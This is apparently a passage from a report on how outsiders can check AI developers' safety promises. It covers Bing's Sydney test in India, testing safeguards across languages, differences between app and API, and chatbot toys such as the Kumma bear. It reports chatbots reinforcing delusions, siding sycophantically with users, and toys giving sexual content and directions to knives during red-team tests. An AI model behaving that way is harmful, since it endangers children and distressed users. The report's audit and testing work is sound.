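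Semafor reported that the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know what the product was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Another user had written that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

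Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The complaint shows that Microsoft missed a warning about its chatbot, whichever model was behind it, but it can't show what GPT-4 did in India.

There is a reasonable case for testing a product in one country first, because problems then reach fewer people and some may not appear in a lab. But a limited test protects later users only if someone reads what the first ones report. After Bing declared its love to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The forum post suggests that users in India had discovered it more than two months earlier.

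Microsoft reacted very differently once the audience was larger. Within days of Roose's conversation appearing on the newspaper's front page, Microsoft and OpenAI were reassuring the public, and by 24 February Microsoft had capped the number of exchanges in a chat. Jordi Ribas, who ran search, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. This contrast is some of the better evidence that visibility matters, because the product and the misbehaviour were similar in both places. But Microsoft also had far more reports in February, so the volume of complaints may have mattered as much as the publicity.

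### What Microsoft told the British government

In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Microsoft (2023) sent the UK government an account of its safety policies. It said that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and that models reaching one would be reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board carried out these reviews, for which staff documented how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product with its added safeguards.

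Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. In a separate passage on the launch of Bing's chatbot, it described extensive red-teaming before a "limited release preview", and an incremental release strategy meant to catch problems early. Neither passage mentions the Indian test.

The statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could be literally true even if the review came after people in India had used the model, so it is weak evidence about any single deployment. The company would also have answered yes if asked only whether it reviews its models. An indicator for a regional launch should therefore record whether the review took place before any member of the public there could use the product.

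It is also odd that Shaw credited a "predecessor" with approving a release in early 2023 if the board's processes began in 2021. Perhaps the companies had a review procedure from 2021 and only later made it a board. In that case, the rules in 2022 may have been looser than those Microsoft described a year later, and Microsoft's staff may not have thought a test in one country needed approval.

### Would it be a breach today?

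The Indian test shows a lapse in an internal process. It predates all the public commitments discussed so far, the earliest of which date from July 2023, so any indicator drawn from those commitments is marked "not covered".

The Indian case is also a less clear example of a neglected regional launch than it first appears, because Microsoft seems to have overridden OpenAI's advice on the main Bing launch too. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of that launch. The known difference is that the main launch was approved, by Shaw's account. Skipping the review in India was a failure of process, but holding it might not have changed much for Gupta, since the chatbot still insulted users after the approved launch.

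A company that repeated the test now could argue that the White House commitments did not apply. They require red-teaming before "major public releases", and the company could say that a trial in one country is not major, or not a release at all. The Seoul commitments would be harder to avoid, because signatories agreed to assess the risks of frontier models before deployment, with no exception for small markets. An unreleased model as far ahead of its rivals as GPT-4 was in 2022 would clearly be a frontier model. A checker would still have to answer "cannot tell" without evidence of what the company had assessed and when.

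### Do the safeguards work in the local language?

The famous Bing complaints were in English, so they don't show how well safeguards work in Hindi or Tamil. Developers also use testers who speak other languages. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had access for several months. Microsoft said red-teamers from different regions kept attacking Bing's chatbot after its release.

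This is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. A tester who speaks Swahili may have tested mostly in English, and with a hundred people covering 45 languages, many languages probably had only a few testers. The numbers also don't include a failure rate for any language. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a good result for it would not carry over to the models deployed in late 2026. Those models have to be tested directly to find out whether they refuse dangerous requests less reliably in some languages than in English.

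The usual design is a matched-prompt test, in which the checker puts the same requests to the same model in several languages. The checker should send each request more than once, because, as Microsoft pointed out about red-teaming, a prompt that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. Native speakers then sort the replies without knowing what result the checker expects. In this invented example, the model receives 200 harmful requests in each language:

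| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Unusable reply | Harmful share of all replies | Harmful share of usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 190 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Language A | 160 | 40 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Language B | 104 | 26 | 70 | 13% | 20% |

Among replies that made sense, the harmful share was the same in Language A and Language B. The model looks safer in B when all replies are counted because 70 of its replies in B were garbled or off the subject. The safeguards may be equally weak in both languages, with the model's poor command of B preventing some harmful answers. If the developer's next model wrote B fluently but refused no more reliably, harmful answers in B could rise from 26 to about 40. That estimate assumes that the 70 requests were like the rest, which may be wrong if the model failed mostly on the difficult ones.

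Harmless requests of similar difficulty help distinguish the two problems. If the model answers 95 percent of them well in English and 60 percent in Language B, it has a language problem. If it refuses many of them in Language B, a low rate of harmful answers in that language may only mean that it refuses almost everything.

Bad translation can also produce a false result. Suppose the checker counts every answer as a failure, and a second translator finds that 20 of the requests in Language A had lost their harmful meaning. The model had answered 15 of those 20, which was appropriate because they were harmless. Without the 20 requests, Language A has 25 failures in 180 requests, or 14 percent instead of 20. The same 20 requests also have to come out of the English set so that the two sets still match.

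Translated requests also miss local dangers, such as a slur used only in that region or a rumour that has led to violence there. Local experts can write a separate set of requests to cover these. That set gives a failure rate for one country, but the rate can't be compared with English because the requests have no English equivalents.

A large gap in protection between languages would be a breach only if the developer had promised a certain level of protection without limiting it to English. Promises rarely include a number, but xAI's old limit was fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. If a framework like that named no language, a checker could reasonably apply the limit to each language the developer supports, though the developer might reply that it meant the average over all use. The Seoul promise to consider the context of use gives a weaker basis for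 claiming a breach. Still, a developer that launched a frontier model in Language A without testing it in that language would have difficulty showing that it had considered that context.

### Age checks, parental controls and helplines

Age checks and parental controls usually run outside the model, so a developer can switch them on country by country. Helplines also depend on the country, since an American phone number is of little use to someone in Nairobi.

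Safety protections can arrive late in a country for good reasons. An age check may collect identity documents or guess a user's age from their behaviour, and privacy law may require changes before the company can do either. A helpline may need a local partner with enough staff to take the calls. But the developer could delay the product until the protections are ready, so the interval to measure is the time from the product's launch to the protections' arrival. If a chatbot reaches a country on 1 March and its parental controls follow on 1 July, families there go 122 days without them.

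The wording of the developer's announcement usually decides whether such a gap breaks a promise. The White House commitment to protect children is too vague to set a date or a list of countries. These invented announcements would lead to different answers if the controls were still missing in Kenya on 1 April:

| Announcement | Answer for Kenya on 1 April |
|---|---|
| "Available to all users worldwide from 1 March" | Not met |
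| "Available in the United States from 1 March" | Not covered |
| "Coming to other countries in the next few weeks", published on 1 March | Cannot tell |

This check requires testers in each country. A tester who only disguises their location may get the wrong version of the app, because the developer can also determine the country from the phone number, payment card or app store. Two testers in different countries should open accounts on the same day, on the same plan and with the same stated age, and save what the app offers them. For helplines, they can compare the number the chatbot gives with the one on the operator's website, which also shows the opening hours and languages spoken. This avoids taking up a crisis worker's time with a test call.

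The accounts of the Bing test do not cover protections of this kind, so they cannot show whether developers tend to introduce them later in smaller markets. To find out, a checker would need launch dates for the product and for each protection in a sample of countries, taken from the developers' notices and confirmed by local testers. If the delays are longest where the local press pays least attention, that would fit the idea that visibility matters. But regulation could produce the same pattern, because countries where the press follows AI closely may also require the protections by law.

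## Testing the same model in the app and through the API

A developer may offer the same model through several access routes, such as a text app, a voice app and the API. Comparing two routes should give the better kind of pair described earlier, with one model deployed in two places. The comparison is also useful in practice because researchers run most of their tests through the API, where they can send thousands of requests automatically, while most people talk to a chatbot in an app.

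### What can differ between routes

The best-known difference between the app and the API is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer writes the app's system prompt, but API requests have none unless the customer supplies one. The app may also filter requests and replies, search the web, or carry over details from earlier chats.

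Some settings differ too. API customers can often choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and how long the model reasons before it replies. The developer chooses most of these settings for the app.

An app can also pass a conversation to a different model. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) saw no indication that this happens when someone uses GPT-4o through the API.

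Even without such a switch, the two routes may not run exactly the same model. A developer could store the weights less precisely on one route, or give that copy extra training. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists nine layers where the routes can differ. The researchers could keep several layers the same and vary two others, but they could not confirm which copy of the model answered. An outside test can therefore show that two routes behave differently, but it usually can't show why. For many promises, showing the difference is enough, because a dangerous answer puts the user at the same risk whether a different model or a different setting caused it.

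### Running a matched test

The checker starts from the wording of the promise and writes requests that would show whether the developer is keeping it. The checker then sends the same requests through both routes at nearly the same time. If the checker tests the app in March and the API in May, an update in April could look like a difference between routes. Kirgis and colleagues found that the behaviour of one endpoint had reversed within two months. Wang and colleagues wrote software that held each request until every app and API session was ready, then submitted them all within seconds.

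To test the app, the checker needs new accounts on the same subscription plan, with memory and personalisation switched off, and a new chat for each request. Small details can make the app and API tests differ. One app turned long pasted text into an attachment, so Wang and colleagues had their software type the requests instead. They also switched off web search where they could. Gemini's app did not allow that, so they asked Gemini not to search, both in the app and through the API.

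These precautions make the app and the API easier to compare, but they make the app less like the one people use. If the promise concerns what users experience, the checker should test the app again with its normal settings.

Testers should record the date, the model name shown in the app and the full name of the endpoint. A name such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 identifies a dated version, while one ending in "latest" does not. Testers should also record whether the requests went straight to the developer. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. They stopped using OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, because its results differed by up to ten points from those of the developers' own endpoints.

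As in a test across languages, each request needs several runs, because the same model may refuse in one run and answer in another. Scarso and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should make replies as repeatable as possible, but GPT-5.1 Chat still refused to rate the claim in 6 of 20 runs through the API and gave a score in the other 14.

When replies to the same request are very similar, a checker learns far more from running 30 different requests a few times each than from running one request 30 times. The design effect, introduced earlier for products that share a model, also applies here. If replies to the same request have a ρ of 0.8, the design effect for 30 runs is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 30 replies provide about as much information about requests in general as 30 ÷ 24.2 = 1.2 unrelated replies.

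Finally, the people judging the replies shouldn't know which route produced each one. The checker can remove app formatting, shuffle the replies and give them to two people to judge separately. This isn't always possible. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the research assistants who graded the app's replies also ran the chats, copying each message by hand, so they knew the route.

### Sending a user to find help

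Kirgis and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was easily led into strange ideas. It opened each conversation with one of 14 messages, several of them about conspiracies or the early signs of mania. In one, the user had slept for two hours and thought it significant that the lifts kept stopping at the right floor. The researchers used each message with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

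Two research assistants looked for eight behaviours in every reply and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages per reply, so they reflect both how often a behaviour occurred and how strong it was.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
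| All four harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Its referral scores totalled about 227 points over 280 replies in the app and 6 points over 280 replies through the API. The ratio is very uncertain because the app's score comes from only 14 conversations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points per reply. The difference in harmful behaviour is more certain. GPT-4o's score for such behaviour was 5.3 points higher through the API, with a standard error of about 2 if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent.

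For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the other direction, with more referrals through the API. The gap was 0.65 with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o at first reinforced delusions much more through the API than in the app, but the gap shrank and had closed after about turn 15. In the app, its referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined. One research assistant noted that the model recommended professional help early in a conversation, then began to escalate rapidly around turn 7. A test of three or four turns would have made the app look much safer than it was in longer conversations.

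The human graders agreed more about referrals than about most other behaviours, and an AI grader found the same overall pattern. A greater weakness is that the researchers reached the API through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which may account for some of the gap. It seems unlikely to explain all of a tenfold or larger difference.

### One injured user and three routes

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a single message of about 120 words. In it, an upset, swearing user described a quarrel over a bottle of perfume that ended in a fall down the stairs and a bump on the forehead. The researchers sent the message to four model families through the voice app, the text app and the API, 30 times for each combination, for a total of 360 replies. They recorded whether each reply told the user to get medical care and whether it asked if the user was safe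 or hurt.

| Model family | Advised care: API | Voice app | Text app | Asked about safety: API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Whether the API or the voice apps look safer depends on the indicator. Every API reply advised medical care, but none asked whether the user was safe. The voice apps asked about safety at least some of the time but left out the medical advice in 5 to 20 of 30 replies. For a head injury, the medical advice is probably more important. Under the British clinical guidance that the researchers used as their standard, anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek medical advice immediately.

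Voice replies were mostly shorter, but length doesn't seem to explain the missing advice in GPT's replies. Nine of its 30 voice replies left the advice out, though their median length was 113 words, almost the same as the 118 in its text app. The falls for GPT and Grok are too large to be chance. The falls for Claude and Gemini, from 30 replies with the advice to 25, are less certain, since a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time.

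The zeros for safety questions need more careful interpretation because the researchers counted only questions, not safety advice. GPT's sample API reply told the user to find a safe place if they felt unsafe, which didn't count. Eight of GPT's 30 API replies also stopped at a length limit, which could have cut off a closing question, though none of the 22 complete replies had one either.

More seriously, three of the four comparisons changed the model as well as the route. Sample replies for Gemini came from 3.5 Flash in the app and the cheaper 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API. GPT and Grok used general models in the app and special audio models through the API. In those three families, the different model could account for the whole gap.

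Claude provides the best comparison, since the sample replies came from Sonnet 5 on every route. It asked about safety in 22 and 23 of 30 app replies and in none through the API. The match was still imperfect because Claude's API did not accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice, such as pitch and pauses. A model given a page of acoustic measurements might respond as if it were analysing a recording, as a person reasonably might.

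The study shows that a developer could test a model's text app, find medical advice in every reply, and miss the omissions in the voice app. It covered only one scenario in one language, so it can't show how often these models protect users in general.

### Higher scores through the API

The API did better than the app in the largest of these comparisons. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times in the app and five times through the API. Six of the nine question sets tested general ability, such as school mathematics and common sense. The other three tested factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy.

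Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the apps, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven chatbots scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent in the apps.

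The sycophancy result is more relevant here than the average gap in mathematics and common sense, which has little to do with most safety promises. The researchers showed each chatbot two versions of 100 personal disputes, one told by the person in the right and one told as if by the person in the wrong. A chatbot failed a pair if it sided with the narrator in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27 percent of the pairs through the API and 56 percent in the app. Across all seven chatbots, the API versions did better on this test by an average of almost 12 points.

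The direction could still change from one test to the next. GPT 5.3 Instant was less biased in the app, scoring 93.9 percent compared with 91.5 percent through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking did better through the API on the same test, so the models ranked differently in the app than through the API. A customer who used the API scores to choose the less biased model would have picked the more biased one for staff who use the app.

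Other studies have found gaps in both directions. In tests by Scarso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 app runs but gave it 25 out of 100 every time through the API. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same claim an average of 36 in the app and 15 through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API, although it noted that one might expect stronger safety restrictions in the apps. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the app and the API in how ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements.

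The gap between the app and the API varies with the model, the behaviour and the date, so the checker has to measure it for the promise in question. Assuming that the API is less safe and subtracting a few points from any app score would therefore be a mistake.

### How much a system prompt changes

If the system prompt caused most of the gap, an API customer could close most of it by copying the developer's prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulating versions of five chatbots' prompts, and the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) Changing the temperature made no significant difference on the two question sets they tried, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight cases.

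The copied prompts did change the models' behaviour. On the sycophancy test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86 percent through the plain API and 67 percent in the app. With the copied prompt, its API score fell to 56 percent, 11 points below the app score it was supposed to match. This shows that outsiders can't recreate the app with the tools they have. The real prompts may still matter, since the copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

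A prompt written for a particular danger can have a much clearer benefit. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, all through APIs. Clinicians wrote the original 106 scenarios and helped draft 22 safety criteria. About half the conversations had no system prompt. The rest had one based on OpenAI's principles for users under 18, which described the user as aged 13 to 17. It instructed the model to encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help.

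The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, and every chatbot improved. The researchers ran several versions of each scenario, in which the teenager might accept help or push back, and counted a failure if the chatbot broke the criterion in any of them. This measure is stricter than the share of conversations that went badly.

The improvement was uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, but many of those replies became only partly adequate, and the share that fully met the criterion rose from about 4 to 18 percent. When a teenager hinted at suicide without mentioning it, chatbots failed to respond properly in 52 percent of cases with or without the prompt. Noticing a hint is harder than refusing romantic roleplay when a user asks for it, and the prompt did not teach the models what to look for.

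The same prompt also helped some models more than others. On urgent dangers such as self-harm and abuse, the failure rate fell from 26.5 to 10.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 51.8 to 48.5 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer therefore has to test even a good prompt with the chosen model.

One AI model played the teenagers and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the replies, although Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the chatbots being tested. Its grades matched the clinicians' majority view in 91 percent of the cases where they had one, but most of those were easy decisions that a criterion did not apply. Agreement was only moderate on ratings of the replies themselves. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The comparison with and without the prompt is more reliable because the same grader judged both.

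### When a system card describes only one route

A system card reports results for the routes to the model that the developer tested. Results from tests that included the app's filters may not apply to an API customer whose product has none, and tests of the model alone may provide little information about the voice app.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 8 percent of restricted biology questions, and the app has a filter that stops seven-eighths of those answers. App users then get a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, while users of an API without the filter get one 8 percent of the time. If the developer has promised a rate below 5 percent, as xAI once did, only the app meets the limit. A card that reports only the 1 percent rate is accurate about the app but would badly mislead an API customer.

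Whether the higher rate breaks the promise depends on the wording:

| Invented promise | Answer for the API |
|---|---|
| "We will not deploy a model by any route if its rate is 5 percent or more" | Not met |
| "Our consumer app will keep the rate below 5 percent" | Not covered |
| "We will publish the results of our safety tests" | Met, if the card includes all the results |
| "Our models will have appropriate safeguards" | Cannot tell |

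In some real promises, developers didn't specify the route, such as the app or the API, through which people would use the model. xAI's old limits applied to deploying a system, which would ordinarily include releasing it through the API. A checker could reasonably test both routes, although xAI might answer that it meant the model as most people used it. The Seoul promise to consider the context of use is relevant to routes as well as languages, so a developer that tested a frontier model only in the text app and then released it by voice could have trouble showing that it had kept its word. But the lack of a voice result in the card doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

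None of the commitments described so far sets a rate for referring users to help or requires a chatbot to ask whether someone is safe, so the gaps these studies found are not breaches on their own. But they give the checker a reason to ask which route the card describes. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also record the access route and setting used to obtain it. If a card leaves this out, the checker should answer "cannot tell" for any route the results may not cover.

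### What a developer can leave to its customers

Developers have good reason to leave some safeguards to the API customer, who usually knows more about the user. If a hospital used a model to summarise accident reports and the model asked "Are you safe right now?", nobody would be there to answer, and the question might end up in a patient's file. A company that screens abusive posts needs a model that will read them without refusing. The prompt for teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* would be wrong for a product that only accountants use. A customer may also know its users' ages and which local helpline to recommend, while the developer sees only the text of a request.

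Customers also pay for control over how the model behaves. If a developer added its app's instructions to every API request, those instructions could conflict with the customer's own. Some customers handle medical or financial records and would not want the developer to monitor their users' conversations. On this view, the missing safety questions in the study by Lee and colleagues reflect a sensible default for a general tool, since the researchers sent no system prompt saying that the user was in distress.

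But many customers can't build the protections that the developer leaves out. A small company may have no one who knows how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. Even with a careful prompt, the chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* failed about a quarter of the time, and Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the apps' behaviour with copied prompts and settings. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers offer an endpoint that behaves as much like the app as possible. A customer with an ordinary chatbot could then use the developer's protections, while the hospital could choose the plain model.

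The argument about knowing the user applies well to age checks, helplines and the tone of a conversation, but it is much weaker for filters that block help with biological weapons. Most of the people at risk from those weapons don't use the customer's product, and almost no customer needs such help. Anyone whose request the app blocked could also open an API account and try again. A developer that promises to guard against catastrophic misuse therefore has little reason to make these filters optional, except for customers it has vetted.

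The developer should at least tell customers which safeguards it leaves out of the API. A line in the system card such as "the API does not include the app's self-harm filter" would take little effort to write. Without it, a customer might read the app's good results and assume that its own product has the same protection.

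## Checking products that API customers build

Two companies are responsible for a chatbot inside a toy or on a bank's website. The API customer writes the system prompt and sells the product. The model's developer sets rules for the model's use, and can monitor the traffic and cut off the customer's access. When such a product behaves badly, a checker has to work out which company promised to prevent it.

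### OpenAI's rules for its customers

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids customers from exposing minors to "graphic self-harm, sexual, or violent content". OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also requires organisations that serve minors to take "reasonable steps" to keep the content safe and age-appropriate. Those steps may include filters, monitoring and age checks, but the guidance leaves the choice largely to the customer. OpenAI reserves the right to audit these customers and can suspend or end their access for repeated or serious violations.

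Customers are also not supposed to process personal data from children under 13 unless they have set up the API so that OpenAI retains none of it. This protects the children's privacy, but it presumably also leaves OpenAI with no old conversations to examine when someone complains about a toy.

For part of 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit their applications and wait for approval before releasing them. It dropped the wait in October and the registration requirement in November, when it announced that it would instead monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

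Most of the policy binds the customer. OpenAI's own promise in it is brief: it monitors for violations and enforces the rules.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 FoloToy advertised it as "powered by GPT-4o", although owners could switch to other models through a website.

The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group, tested the bear for its annual report on toy safety, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four AI toys for less than $200 each, including some of the best-known. One could not hold an internet connection. The other three were Kumma, a robot called Miko 3, and a stuffed rocket from the company Curio called Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Adult researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects,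 sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of a conversation and during conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

Some of Kumma's safeguards failed even in short conversations. When a researcher asked where to find knives, the bear suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, but also recommended getting an adult's help. On sex and drugs, it tended to give a little information early in a conversation and then change the subject.

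Kumma was less restrained in longer conversations. After harmless talk about the cartoon Peppa Pig, a researcher mentioned the word "kink", and Kumma explained several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour, it became more explicit and brought up sexual ideas that the researcher had not mentioned. PIRG did not report how long this took in each conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

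PIRG conceded that a child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way. This is less important because Kumma continued on its own after one word from the researcher. A bigger limitation is that the toys answered the same question differently each time and PIRG published a selection of replies, so the tests show that Kumma could fail badly but not how often it did.

One of the replies also can't count against OpenAI, because Kumma was running a model from the French developer Mistral when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

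Curio's rocket refused most of the same questions, even in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's information, so the rocket may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, Curio's own safeguards probably explain much of the difference.

### The suspension and the return to sale

Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI cited its usage policies and said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. The report came out on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

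FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and announced a safety audit of the whole range, but resumed selling them before the end of the month. In *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, Landymore quoted the company's statement that it had completed "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, thought a week seemed short but said the real question was whether the toys performed better.

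The Kumma bear no longer failed in the same ways when PIRG retested it that December. PIRG tested it again for its 2026 report, along with six other toys, and the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

It is less clear why the original safeguards were so weak. FoloToy told two American senators that it limited the range of replies in children's modes and worked with TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), the senators asked why the safeguards had failed in PIRG's tests and whether TÜV Rheinland had ever tested an AI product. A checker should ask the same about the laboratory behind any certificate on a toy's box, since it may have tested only the battery and the stuffing.

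### Which model does the bear use now?

Nobody outside the two companies has established which model Kumma used after its return. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have been wrong or lying about its own product, may have opened a new account under another name, or may have been using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, though GPT-5.1 is not one of those.

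FoloToy could also have bought access from a reseller. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to have its approval to give others direct access to its models, which should make buying through a reseller harder.

OpenAI deserves more credit if FoloToy's suspension lasted, but a checker could not tell whether it did. If FoloToy lost access for good, the suspension worked, and the bear behaved better in 2026 because of another model or FoloToy's new filters. If FoloToy regained access through another account, OpenAI enforced its rule for a few days or weeks and then failed to notice the company's return.

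### Having a rule and detecting violations

OpenAI had a rule against what Kumma did and enforced it quickly, but only after outsiders had bought the toy, tested it and published the results.

A promise to have a rule is easy to keep, and a checker can confirm it by reading the policy. Detecting violations is much harder, and OpenAI promised only to monitor for them, not to find a particular share of them or to find them within a certain time. The indicator "Did OpenAI monitor FoloToy's traffic?" is marked "cannot tell" because OpenAI's systems may have missed the conversations, or may have flagged them without anyone acting. The indicator "Did OpenAI find the problem before outsiders did?" is marked "not covered" because OpenAI had not promised to do so, although the answer appears to be no.

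Monitoring might understandably miss a toy like this. A conversation about sex doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules if the user is an adult, so an automated filter needs information that the product is for children. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma. A small company's traffic is also a tiny part of the total, and explicit conversations with the bear may have been rare until PIRG started testing it.

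An AI developer could get much of the missing information by asking customers for it. For a March 2026 report, PIRG signed up for developer access with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children.

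Asking customers is only a start, though. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that PIRG built a simulated teddy bear on Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. No child used these prototypes, so the test can't show whether any of the three companies would have caught a real product later.

OpenAI responded that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help prevent customers from using its services to harm minors. It did not say how many customers it had caught this way. That number would be useful because a developer that finds a bad customer by itself has little reason to announce it. OpenAI's monitoring can work without outside help, and in 2025 it led the company to withdraw a version of o4-mini. But that fault was in OpenAI's own model, and the company could find it without knowing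 anything about a customer's product.

### Slower responses in 2026

Google has a stricter rule than OpenAI, since developers may not build anything meant for minors on its models. Even so, PIRG came across five or more toys for sale on the internet whose sellers said they ran on Google's Gemini models. If the claims were true, Google could have found these violations by searching a shopping site, without reading any conversations. Some sellers may have used the Gemini name falsely, and others may have had separate agreements with Google. Google had published a case study about Miko, the robot's maker, that seemed to imply Gemini helped provide the safeguards for Miko's products.

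The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, failed PIRG's tests in two successive years. Alilo promised "a rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, but in November 2026 the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find bleach and knives. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda produced a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. Daily Voice did not name the models behind the toys, so readers cannot tell from its account which developer should have acted.

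Shops reacted faster. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. Ten days later, Wingfield (2026) reported in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had stopped selling toys such as the panda and the bunny. Amazon now requires AI toy brands to be "pre-approved", according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). OpenAI dropped a similar approach for its API in 2022.

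### How to test a customer's product

PIRG's method is a good basis for an outside check, with some additions to make the results easier to compare.

1. Identify the model. The product page, the privacy policy and the settings may each name one, but a name on a page is only the seller's claim. Even for Kumma, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked* gives the model as GPT-4o mini, while FoloToy's product page gave GPT-4o. The checker should ask both companies, and record the selected model beside every reply if the user can change it.

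2. Buy the product from an ordinary shop, without telling the maker. Test it with the default settings and, if it asks for an age, the youngest age in its advertised range.

3. Write the questions in advance and ask each one several times, both at the start of a conversation and after a long one. One set should sound like a child. Another can be more persistent, as PIRG's researchers were, but the results should be separate. The transcript should show who introduced each dangerous topic, since a toy that raises it unprompted has failed more seriously.

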